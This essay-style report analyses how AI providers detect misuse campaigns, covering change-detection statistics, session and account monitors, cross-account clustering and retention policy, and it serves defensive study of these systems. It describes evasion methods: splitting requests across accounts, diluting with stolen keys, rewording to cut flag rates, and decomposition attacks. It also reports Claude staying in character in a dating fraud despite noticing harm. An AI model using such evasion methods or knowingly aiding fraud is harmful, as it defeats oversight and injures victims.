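Using many accounts briefly is even more effective. If the operators abandon each account after 100 requests, the classifier would have to flag about 14 of those requests to set off the alarm, and it flags five on average. Fewer than one account in a thousand would set it off. The formula h/D assumes that the campaign continues until someone notices it. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* says that the usual criteria may not be appropriate for temporary changes.

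Splitting requests across accounts would gain a campaign nothing if the provider could count all the campaign's requests together. But it is hard to know which accounts belong together, and Brown and colleagues designed their 2026 monitor to address that problem.

A stolen key helps the attacker in a different way, because the owner's legitimate requests dilute the attacker's. If the campaign sends a tenth of the traffic on the key, the classifier flags 1.4% of all requests instead of 1%. The divergence drops from 0.041 to 0.00072, and the alarm goes off after about 25,600 requests, about 2,560 of them from the campaign.

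Dilution has multiplied the campaign's own requests by nearly six and the total traffic by more than fifty. From here, each halving of the campaign's share roughly doubles the number of requests it can send before the alarm and quadruples the total. The delay may still be short, since a busy company could send 25,600 requests in an hour. But a thief who takes ten such keys and stays at a tenth of the traffic on each could send about 25,600 requests of their own before the average key set off its alarm.

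### Requests that depend on each other

These figures assume independent requests, known patterns, steady ordinary use and an adversary who doesn't react. Real traffic violates all of these assumptions. Several 2026 papers show how the theory works in practice by applying change detection to language models, though they study changes other than misuse. For example, *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies Page's rule to the text of a single prompt, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) covers companies that replace the model behind a service without saying so. The delays measured in these papers don't carry over to misuse campaigns, but some of the practical problems also arise there.

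Requests usually come in bursts on one subject. A nurse asking about overdoses may trigger ten flags in one session and none for the next month. Suppose sessions are ten requests long, the classifier flags either all ten or none, and it flags 1% of ordinary sessions. A monitor that treats the requests as independent adds 16 to its running total for one flagged session, and a second flagged session within the next 30 or so sets off the alarm. False alarms would come every few thousand requests instead of every 100 million.

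The provider can fix this by scoring each session once. If the classifier flags 5% of campaign sessions, the earlier calculation applies again, but the alarm now takes about 450 sessions, or 4,500 requests.

Dependence between observations can also help the monitor. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat use of a model as one connected history, because people choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of CUSUM, analysed by Tze Leung Lai, that scores each observation by its probability given everything before it. The delay is then roughly h divided by the average evidence that each new observation adds.

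A provider would need that version to detect the false applicant, whose second CV was suspicious only because of the first. A classifier that sees one request at a time might flag this campaign no more often than other users' work. D would then be zero, and adding up the flags would not help.

### An unknown pattern

To use Page's rule, the provider has to guess f1, the pattern of campaign requests, and a wrong guess can greatly delay the alarm. Suppose the rule is set for campaigns that draw flags on 5% of requests, but the combined rate on the stolen key is 1.4%. The total then falls on average, as it does when there is no campaign, by 0.018 per request. Only an unlikely run of flags could set off the alarm, which would take around 20 million requests instead of 25,600.

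If the provider can list the likely patterns, it can run a separate total for each. With seven patterns, it can raise h by log 7, or 1.95, to keep false alarms as rare, which lengthens the delay by only about a tenth if one of the seven is right. Veeravalli and Banerjee cover more general methods, which average over a whole family of patterns or fit the most likely one to the data. As false alarms become rarer, these methods come close to the speed of a monitor tuned to the correct pattern from the start. But they may need the whole history or a long stretch of it, which is a problem for a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days.

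*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) averages seven running totals to detect a hacked server leaking a model's weights through its responses. The alarm took a median of 6 to 14 responses for strong signals but more than 250 for some weak ones.

When nobody can list the patterns in advance, a monitor can learn them from the data. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses past data at each step to estimate how the stream has changed, then "bets" on the next observation. Correct bets increase its winnings, and it raises an alarm when the winnings pass a threshold. Because it places each bet before the next observation arrives, its winnings aren't expected to grow while nothing has changed, which limits false alarms.

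In one test, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. Their adaptive monitors detected this change sooner than the fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. The fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, which soon included whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor given a description of the change was surprisingly slow because the description matched the data poorly.

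This is encouraging for detecting new types of campaign, but a jump from 52% to 88% is very large. A monitor that has to learn the pattern from a campaign's requests needs some of them first, and they are scarce in a diluted stream.

Even a well-trained monitor can be much slower than the theoretical best. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tests detectors meant to catch the moment when a model starts making things up. It estimates that the shortest possible average delay is 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the change, and they caught it less than a third of the time. Counting each miss as a delay to the end of the text raised their average to 56–66 tokens.

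Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the underlying data. Recalibrating the score made no difference. Adding up flags can't recover useful evidence that the classifier discarded before producing them. The 450-request example avoids this problem only because it starts from flags whose rates the provider already knows.

### Changes in ordinary use

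The pattern of ordinary requests, f0, also changes. A new model may attract different customers, or a news story may prompt thousands of people to ask about a virus. Suppose the share of ordinary requests that the classifier flags rises from 1% to 2% and the provider doesn't adjust the monitor. False alarms would then occur about once every 70,000 requests. If the share passed 2.5%, every ordinary account's total would tend to climb, and anyone who used the service for long enough would set off the alarm.

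The same problem arises without drift if customers have different normal flag rates. A security company's honest work might trigger flags on 3% of its requests every day. A provider that raises h for everyone to accommodate such customers will take longer to detect real campaigns.

A provider could instead compare each account with its own recent behavior, but a patient attacker can then shift the baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated a group of AI agents that learned from one another while the facts around them changed. Alarm limits fixed at the start produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned, and limits based on the last 200 steps avoided most of these. The researchers then had one agent switch to giving bad answers. The moving limits detected the switch when it took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved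 with it, and the group's accuracy slowly declined without a clear alarm.

Their explanation applies to CUSUM as well. Once the whole reference period falls after the change, the monitor treats the changed behaviour as normal. If a provider compares an account with its own last 30 days, the account can look normal again after a month of steady misuse. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all genuine change and catch every adversary.

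This is less of a problem for misuse detection than it sounds, because the monitor detects only that behaviour has changed, while a misuse classifier can look for particular content. It can flag a request for ransomware even if the user worked up to it over six months. A provider can also compare an account with similar customers, not just with its own past. Gradual change is a bigger threat when each request is innocent on its own, because the change may then be most of the evidence.

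### Adversaries who adapt

Ramtin and colleagues study an attacker who knows the monitor's false alarm rate and chooses an attack pattern to suit it. Against an attacker with a fixed pattern, the detection delay grows with log(γ), where γ is the mean number of requests between false alarms. An attacker who adapts can make the delay grow in proportion to γ. In the worked example, this would raise the delay from hundreds of requests to tens of millions.

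But most of those millions would have to be cover traffic. For the 1% and 5% classifier, their formulas imply that a campaign gets the most requests past the monitor when it makes up about one in 1,300 of an account's requests. The alarm then takes about 24 million requests on average, of which about 19,000 are the campaign's. By the same formulas, an undiluted campaign triggers the alarm after an average of 330 requests. A thief with a large company's key gets the cover traffic free, but anyone else has to generate and pay for millions of harmless requests.

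Rewording requests takes the operators much less effort than adding cover traffic. If they learn to phrase their requests so that the classifier flags 2% of them instead of 5%, the mean delay rises from 450 requests to 4,700, even without cover traffic. Blocked requests help them learn, because each one shows them a wording to avoid. A monitor that adds up flags silently gives them no such feedback before it raises the alarm, but the model answers every request until then.

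## Monitoring within a session and an account

How soon a provider can raise an alarm depends mostly on how much evidence its monitor gets from each request, which depends on what else the monitor reads. The false applicant's second CV, for example, was suspicious only when read alongside the first. Providers run several kinds of monitor on the same traffic, which differ mainly in how much history they cover.

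| Monitor | What it reads | When it runs | What it produces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | One request and its answer | Before or during the answer | A score, sometimes a block | Requests that look harmless alone |
| Session monitor | The conversation or agent run so far | After each step, or every few steps | A score for the session, sometimes a stop | Work split over several sessions |
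| Session summaries | A short description of each session | After the session | A flag for a reviewer | Details the summary left out |
| Account record | Stored requests from one account | With each new request, or on a schedule | A judgement about the user | Use of other accounts, and deleted requests |

### Single exchanges

Safeguards that judge one exchange work best when the request makes its malicious purpose clear. An Iranian user whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006 built spyware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's direct, overtly malicious requests. The user then split the projects into ordinary web-development tasks across smaller sessions, where the safeguards were less consistent. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those later sessions, but the user ended up with a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, as well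 as a fake antivirus login page that collected passwords.

Similarly, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian surveillance units that Anthropic banned, but often helped them write the surveillance software.

Sometimes a classifier can't tell harmful use from legitimate use even when it has all the relevant content. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins and to catalogue venom molecules. Its biology classifier let most of this work through by design. It is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these were new compounds that could become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the good uses and prevent the bad ones when the requests are the same, and that a provider also needs to know who the customer is and keep some record of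 what they do.

Brown and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark to measure how much a monitor can learn from single requests after an attacker has split a harmful question into innocuous ones. They needed questions that a safe model would refuse, or the attacker would have no reason to split them. The questions also had to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, or the attacker wouldn't need the provider's model. Existing tests were too mild, since Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered rather than refused more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

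The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, which produced 4,800 questions. Three strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them, and Claude refused 1,227 of those. The last filter kept only questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. The official answers are the ones the three models agreed on, so a few may be wrong. But the biology questions seem to test real skill. Across ten models, scores on them had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions.

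Splitting the questions worked well against the most cautious models. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, mostly because it refused. When a small model broke each question up, sent GPT-5 the parts and combined the answers, 50.6% were right, though some of these may have been lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. In an analysis of these attacks, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts. A provider that recorded the parts GPT-5 didn't answer would have had some evidence of the attack.

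To test detection, Brown and colleagues mixed parts of the refused questions with parts of ordinary WMDP questions and had a classifier tell them apart. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

| Classifier | Split-up questions | Jailbreaks |
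|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard, trained on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Jailbreaks are prompts written to trick a model into answering something it would normally refuse. They are easier to detect than harmful questions split across several requests, because a jailbreak prompt still contains the harmful question. No single part of a split-up question reveals it, and each part looked more harmless as the attacker used more parts. Even the 0.76 figure overstates the defender's performance, because the defender trained on output from the same model that wrote the test prompts.

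However, the "harmless" requests in this benchmark also concerned hazardous biology or cybersecurity, only in a milder form. It would be much easier to pick out a question about viral mutations from traffic about recipes and spreadsheets. The benchmark is closer to the problem of monitoring a customer who really is a virologist.

### Whole sessions

A session monitor rechecks the conversation as it grows. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2025) tested this design on question answering, image generation and agent tasks that had been split into sub-tasks. After each sub-task, a small model classified whether the sequence so far was harmful as a whole. With a carefully written prompt, it reached a defence success rate of 93%, better than the reasoning model o3-mini in the same role, while cutting the cost by 90% and the waiting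 time by half. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in unrelated tasks.

Using a small model matters because rereading a session takes a lot of computation. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, reading every step once takes 200,000 tokens, but rereading the whole session after every step takes about 20 million. Rereading it only after every tenth step reduces this to 2.1 million, but can delay an alert by up to nine steps. Storing the intermediate calculations for unchanged text also saves a lot of computation.

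Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, avoid the rereading by attaching a small classifier to the model. It reads the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model already computes for every token, and carries a running state from one token to the next. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of agent activity. In the test, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless agent runs in a calibration set.

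With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues' classifier reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%, although that figure leaves out the cost of the extra GPU the classifier ran on. False positives are a bigger obstacle. A provider with a million harmless agent runs a day could get up to 50,000 false flags, too many to ban users based on a flag alone. The classifier would be more useful for deciding which sessions deserve a slower and more careful check. The headline figure also counts chunks that someone had labelled as harmful, so it is little guide to how well the classifier would work on a session in which every chunk looks fine.

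Session monitors can recognize a harmful run without flagging it at the right moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on synthetic agent runs, some with harmful tasks split into parts and others with injections, which are malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads. Monitors told to look at the agent's actions could separate harmful runs from harmless ones in both groups, while monitors told to look at content did not generalize to injections. On the split-up tasks, though, even the action-based monitors put their first flag inside the harm window, the part of the run where the harm occurs, in only 33–50% of harmful runs. In the rest, the first flag came too early, too late or not at all.

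An early flag can shorten the measured time to detection even if it has nothing to do with the eventual harm. If the monitor flags a harmless third step of a run and the attack begins at the fortieth, a reviewer who checks promptly will find nothing and may clear the user. When a study reports only whether a monitor flagged the run, readers can't tell such a flag from a real early warning.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also finds that monitors flag sessions in which the agent refused to help. It treats these flags as mistakes, since a refusal prevents the harm. But a refused request can also be an early sign of a campaign, as in the Chinese police cases. A provider would do best to record "harmful request, refused" separately from "harmful help given". Both are evidence about the user, but if the agent helped, somebody may also need to warn a victim.

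Monitoring individual sessions would miss some frauds, even if it were done perfectly. In the dating-app scheme GTG-15001, Claude played thousands of fake singles under instructions that resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the way the operator made money was visible in any exchange. In a few sampled cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when people on the app mentioned serious illness, but stayed in character. A monitor that covered the reasoning as well as the replies might have caught those cases.

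Users can also start a new session. GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles, used separate instances of Claude to write code, do research and review the code. The group hid what the software was for and split the work so that no one session showed its full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group got far enough to test-fire a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours.

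Attackers can easily carry information from one session to the next. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations, saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each new session could continue from the last. A monitor that retains nothing from earlier sessions has less information about such a campaign than the agent carrying it out.

### Summaries of sessions

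The least resource-intensive way to look across sessions is to compare short descriptions of them, as in the hierarchical summaries of Sumers and colleagues. If each 20,000-token session is reduced to a 200-token summary, a hundred summaries are as long as one full session. A reviewer or a model can then practically notice that an account's user has spent three weeks working on login pages for banks that don't employ them.

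The weakness of a summary is that it leaves out details before anyone knows which ones matter. A reasonable summary of the false applicant's first session would be "the user asked for a CV for an experienced web developer", and the session two days later would get the same summary. Both would be accurate, but they would omit the names, which are the only evidence of fraud. The provider could have the summariser always record names, places and employers, but that would help only with frauds that those details reveal, and it would mean keeping more personal information.

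*Magnet* (2026) tested harmful work spread over several sessions. Splitting the work this way succeeded across different subjects and model families, and monitors that looked at one session at a time failed because no session contained the goal. Compressing the history into a single kind of signal didn't fix this, because noisy content could fool the monitors and the compression lost the relevant signal.

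It proposes tracking what the user has got the model to produce instead of trying to infer what the user intends. For the group in Yemen, the record would list control software, then position estimation, then a flight simulation. Each item has innocent uses, but together they make up most of a guidance system, whatever the user says they are for.

This seems promising for weapons and malware, where the finished product has recognisable parts. It would help less with the false applicant, who accumulates only a CV and some working code. It also can't distinguish the group in Yemen from a university rocketry team, whose ledger might look almost identical, so the provider would still have to find out who the customer was.

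### The account's record

Keeping the requests themselves avoids deciding too early what to leave out. Brown and colleagues tried a simple version, in which a classifier reads the user's last few dozen requests (always fewer than 100, because it can read only a limited amount at once). This worked when about half the user's requests were harmful, but failed when the user sent so many harmless requests in between that the harmful ones were no longer among those the classifier read.

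Their better version keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones. It works in four steps:

1. The version of Llama Guard trained on the attack scores every request.
2. For each user, the system stores the 30 requests with the highest scores, however old they are.
3. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the stored requests, from most to least suspicious, and judges whether the user is harmful.
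4. If the answer is yes, the system refuses the user's later requests.

A rough calculation shows why it helps to give the reader a user's highest-scoring requests rather than the latest ones. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC of 0.76 puts the curves about one standard deviation apart. If 40 of a user's 400 requests are harmful and evenly spread, the latest 30 contain about three of them, while the 30 highest-scoring contain about eleven. With only four harmful requests in 400, the 30 highest-scoring contain about one, which gives the reader almost no evidence of misuse.

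Brown and colleagues tested the system on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. Scoring users on their histories instead of scoring single requests raised the AUC of trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised that of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Presumably the larger model is better at identifying what scattered requests have in common. Diluting the harmful requests still substantially raised the false positive rate for every classifier tested.

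Under the same bell-curve assumption, a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would catch only about 21% of harmful users if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and about 6% if it wrongly flagged 0.1%. If 100 of a provider's million users were running campaigns, the monitor set to the 1% rate would flag about 21 of them along with about 10,000 harmless users. Refusing all further requests from everyone flagged, as in the fourth step, would be hard to defend. The same monitor could still be quite valuable for choosing which accounts to review more closely.

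The experiment doesn't measure time to detection either. The monitor gives a verdict on a user history of random length, and the experiment doesn't record when the first correct flag would have come. The attacks in the benchmark used at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. If a monitor needed the whole history of a user who sent 400 requests, half of them harmful, that user could have finished at least sixteen questions before the monitor reached its verdict.

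The procurement case GTG-27006 shows what an account record could add. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. The goods included German-made magnetometers, several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrews, most for delivery through China or Hong Kong. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

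That description fits the quotes and tenders Claude wrote for this user, but not the briefings it drafted to the user's director. Those acknowledged that European export controls blocked direct supply and explained how to route the goods through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". A classifier trained to look for sanctions evasion might have flagged the briefings on their own. The account record connects them to the user's other requests, so a polite email asking for the price of a magnetometer looks more suspicious to a reviewer who has read one. A monitor that keeps the most suspicious requests would retain the briefing however many price enquiries followed.

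Keeping such a record takes little extra computing. Brown and colleagues' system stores 30 requests per user and makes one additional model call for each new request. A provider could avoid most of those calls by running the larger model only when a new request enters the top 30. For a user whose habits don't change, about 107 of the first 400 requests would do so.

### How long providers keep requests

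Getting permission to keep the requests at all is harder, because many business customers have good reasons to object. OpenAI points out that they send it financial records, health data and unpublished research, and that letting a provider store such material can break promises they have made to their own clients. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and that adding another company to hold their data means notifying every client and rewriting contracts. Thieves can also steal stored copies and courts can demand them, and nearly all of the stored data comes from people who have done nothing wrong.

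The safety argument for retention is that a provider can't find a pattern in requests it has deleted. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. The failed attempts are alarming only when seen together. Espionage and extortion campaigns pose the same problem over a longer period. Retention can also protect customers. If a thief steals a bank's API key, a provider with no record of the bank's normal use has little to compare the thief's requests with.

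Zero data retention goes only to vetted businesses, which are unlikely to run misuse campaigns themselves but may resell access to people who do. The platform that served virologists used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users were asking. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

In June 2026 Anthropic made data retention a condition of using its most capable models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI believed it could serve its most advanced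 models safely without keeping business customers' data. Anthropic has since moved some way towards OpenAI's position. Its support page *Covered Models* gives the current rules and lists the models they apply to.

| Business service | What the provider keeps | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos models | Requests and answers for at least 30 days | A temporary option on Fable models, for eligible customers' internal use |
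| Earlier Claude models | Depends on the customer's settings | Available to eligible customers |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default | Available to eligible customers |

Both companies make exceptions. Anthropic keeps requests longer if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material even for customers with zero data retention, because it has to report them. Thirty days is also common elsewhere in the industry, according to Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026).

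For a campaign that sends 40 requests each working day, 30 days is long enough if the classifier flags 5% of them. The alarm described in the previous section would then come well within that window, but it would come months too late if the classifier flagged only 2%.

But a monitor that adds up flags needs only the flags, and providers can keep those far longer than the text. In 2024, Anthropic's policy was to keep safety classification scores for seven years for all its products. A provider with such a policy could keep counting flags long after deleting the requests. Deletion is a bigger problem when the evidence is a contradiction between two requests that each scored as harmless, as with the two CVs, because the scores don't preserve the contents of the requests.

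Both companies' systems for searching customer-held data are now reaching customers. Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, uses automated monitors to scan a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the system entered public beta in November. When it finds something, it writes the customer's security team a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses.

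OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, began rolling out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report from CBINEWS, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who argues that Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should hold the evidence. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He expects the technology to work and thinks verification will be the hard part. He seems right about verification, because an investigator who sees only "cyber misuse, high severity" can't tell a break-in from an authorised security test without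 the customer's help.

These systems should clearly shorten time to detection compared with ordinary zero data retention, which doesn't allow alerts about patterns. They may do less to shorten time to containment. Anthropic says its flags go directly to the customer, whose staff take over from there. That should work well for a bank with a stolen key, because the bank wants the thief out and can cancel the key itself. It works badly if the customer is misusing the model or earns money from people who are. Neither company said in its announcement how many campaigns its system has caught, or how quickly, so outsiders can't yet compare the two systems or judge them against plain 30-day retention.

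### Which account the record belongs to

All of this assumes that one account corresponds to one user. Brown and colleagues say explicitly that their monitor needs to trace every request back to the same person, even across sessions. GTG-30006 used free accounts in 16 separate organisations. If the work was spread evenly among them, a complete record of any one account would have contained about 6% of the work.

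Many unrelated people can also share one account. Anthropic found an account that a reseller used as a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it to write an entire grant application on the immune defences of orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A list of the account's 30 most suspicious requests would have mixed this customer's questions with everyone else's, and a ban would have cut off every customer. To follow the people behind such accounts, a provider has to compare requests across accounts, as Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor does.

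## Linking activity across many accounts

Over ten days in 2026, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic found that Moonshot had spread the requests over 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The average account therefore sent about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day.

The classifier in the earlier example, which flags 5% of a campaign's requests, would flag about three of those 56, and an alarm requires at least 12 flags. Tracking each account for longer wouldn't have helped either. The requests came from real people who thought they were using Kimi, so even a complete record of one account would probably have looked like a light user with varied interests. To detect the campaign, Anthropic had to recognize that thousands of these accounts were connected.

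### What the accounts have in common

A provider can link accounts by the content of their requests, such as parts of the same task, reused instructions or the same pasted text. It can also link them by the circumstances of the requests, such as a shared payment card, network address, device, daily pattern of activity or way of signing up. The investigator found the false applicant's second account through a payment card, but could also have found it through the content of the requests, because both accounts were used to work on the same employer's website.

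When operators are careless, payment details, timing and request metadata give strong evidence that accounts are linked. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a group of accounts run by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that shared payment methods and had identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Request metadata led investigators to individual researchers at the company. But operators can pay for separate identifying details for each account. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. The content of requests is harder to vary, because the parts of a task eventually have to fit together.

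Innocent users also send similar prompts and share network addresses. Students in one hall of residence have the same address, and Khilar (2026) points out in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline. A campaign therefore stands out only if it looks more unusual than every harmless group that week.

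### A monitor that compares accounts

Brown and colleagues built a distributed attack to test their 2026 monitor. A weak model, gpt-oss-120b, splits a hacking exercise into narrow jobs, describes them as ordinary engineering, and hands them to separate GPT-5.2 agents that are not given the goal. The weak model solved about 37% of the hard exercises this way, but couldn't solve any of them alone.

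A standard monitor reads one conversation at a time. At modest false positive rates, it almost always caught an attack that split the work within a single conversation, but it caught an attack that spread the work across conversations only about 20% of the time. It typically stopped the single-conversation attack while the agent was still gaining access, whereas the distributed attack could carry out essentially the whole break-in before the monitor caught it.

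The new monitor handles each incoming request in five steps:

1. A small language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness.
2. A second model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of related conversations. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
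4. The cluster stores the text and its score, and the monitor adds up the cluster's highest scores.
5. If the request looks suspicious enough by itself, or the cluster's total passes a threshold, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier entries and decides whether to refuse it.

Suppose the threshold in the last step requires five entries that each score at least 0.3 and add up to at least 2. Five accounts send one request each about different parts of one company's login system, and the requests score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. A standard monitor would let all of them through. Their scores total 2.1, so after the fifth request the cluster goes to the model that reads across accounts. That model is prompted to give more weight to a pattern that appears in several sessions than to repetition within one.

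Clustering makes the comparison fast enough for live traffic. A provider with a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters would compare each new request with 5,000 cluster centres instead of a million conversations. Reading across accounts takes much longer, but few requests need it. For about 99% of requests, the monitor added almost no delay beyond that of a standard monitor.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. The next table compares the two monitors. It gives the delay in attacker turns, counting each missed campaign at its full length. A dash means the paper's text doesn't state the figure.

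| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaign recall | False positive rate | 99th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | – |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | – |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% | – |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | – |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% | 25.4 steps |
| 100 | Standard | 68.3% | – | 37.2 steps |
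| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% | – |

The drop from 37.2 steps to 25.4 is about 32%, but it probably reflects detection speed less than it seems to. The better monitor still missed 15% of campaigns, and each missed campaign is counted at its full length. The slowest 1% are therefore probably campaigns that the monitor never caught, so the figure mainly reflects how long those ran. With only 50 attacks, it may also depend on one or two of them. The median delay for campaigns that both monitors caught would be more informative.

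The false positive rates are better evidence that comparing accounts helps. To catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor had to refuse more than twice as many harmless conversations as the monitor that compared accounts.

Even so, refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations would be far too many for a general service. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 43,000 of them. If the errors were spread evenly, a programmer who started ten conversations a day would be wrongly refused at least once on about one day in three. In the experiment, 4.3% of the 27,200 harmless conversations is about 1,170, more than four times the number of harmful conversations.

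In practice, the errors would concentrate on people whose work resembles an attack, such as those who test their own company's defences. The experiment's policy was also deliberately strict and forbade the hacking exercises that security students use for practice. A provider could reduce the harm by responding more mildly, for example with a downgrade, which is annoying but better than a ban. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade in Claude Fable 5.

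### Attackers who know about the monitor

Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and clusters, which real attackers can't, and they made over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. Changing names and vocabulary could scatter related jobs across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. In response, Brown and colleagues had the monitor consult several nearby clusters instead of one. The testers also found that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false alarms.

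The exercise also showed that the monitor was good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed for. People trying to trick a model tend to reuse a prompt with small changes, even after switching accounts, so the monitor receives several versions of the same trick. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

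A bigger problem for real providers is that campaigns are much rarer in their traffic than in these tests. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as they added harmless traffic, up to 100 harmless conversations per harmful one. In real traffic, the ratio could easily be 10,000 to one or higher. Harmless conversations would then fill the clusters, and some would resemble each other as closely as the parts of an attack.

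Khilar found the same problem using a different method. The study mixed real users from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, with 50 simulated accounts that were copying a model, each sending no more requests than a typical user. Monitors that judged accounts separately caught almost nothing, while those that looked for groups of accounts with similar interests caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

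But the campaign made up at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. When its share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no monitor that caught campaigns reliably at a usable false alarm rate. The group monitor also analyzed a week of traffic at a time, so an alert could come days after a campaign began. When it raised an alert, nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts.

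The monitor also couldn't detect intent. When three or ten harmless accounts ran a standard maths test through the model, it raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as for a real copying campaign. A company comparing AI models before buying one might well run the same kind of test.

Hiding reduced what a campaign gained, though. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each simulated campaign. The campaigns that escaped every monitor improved the model at most 42% as much as an easily detectable one did, because they had to ask fewer useful questions to blend in.

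### The distillation campaigns

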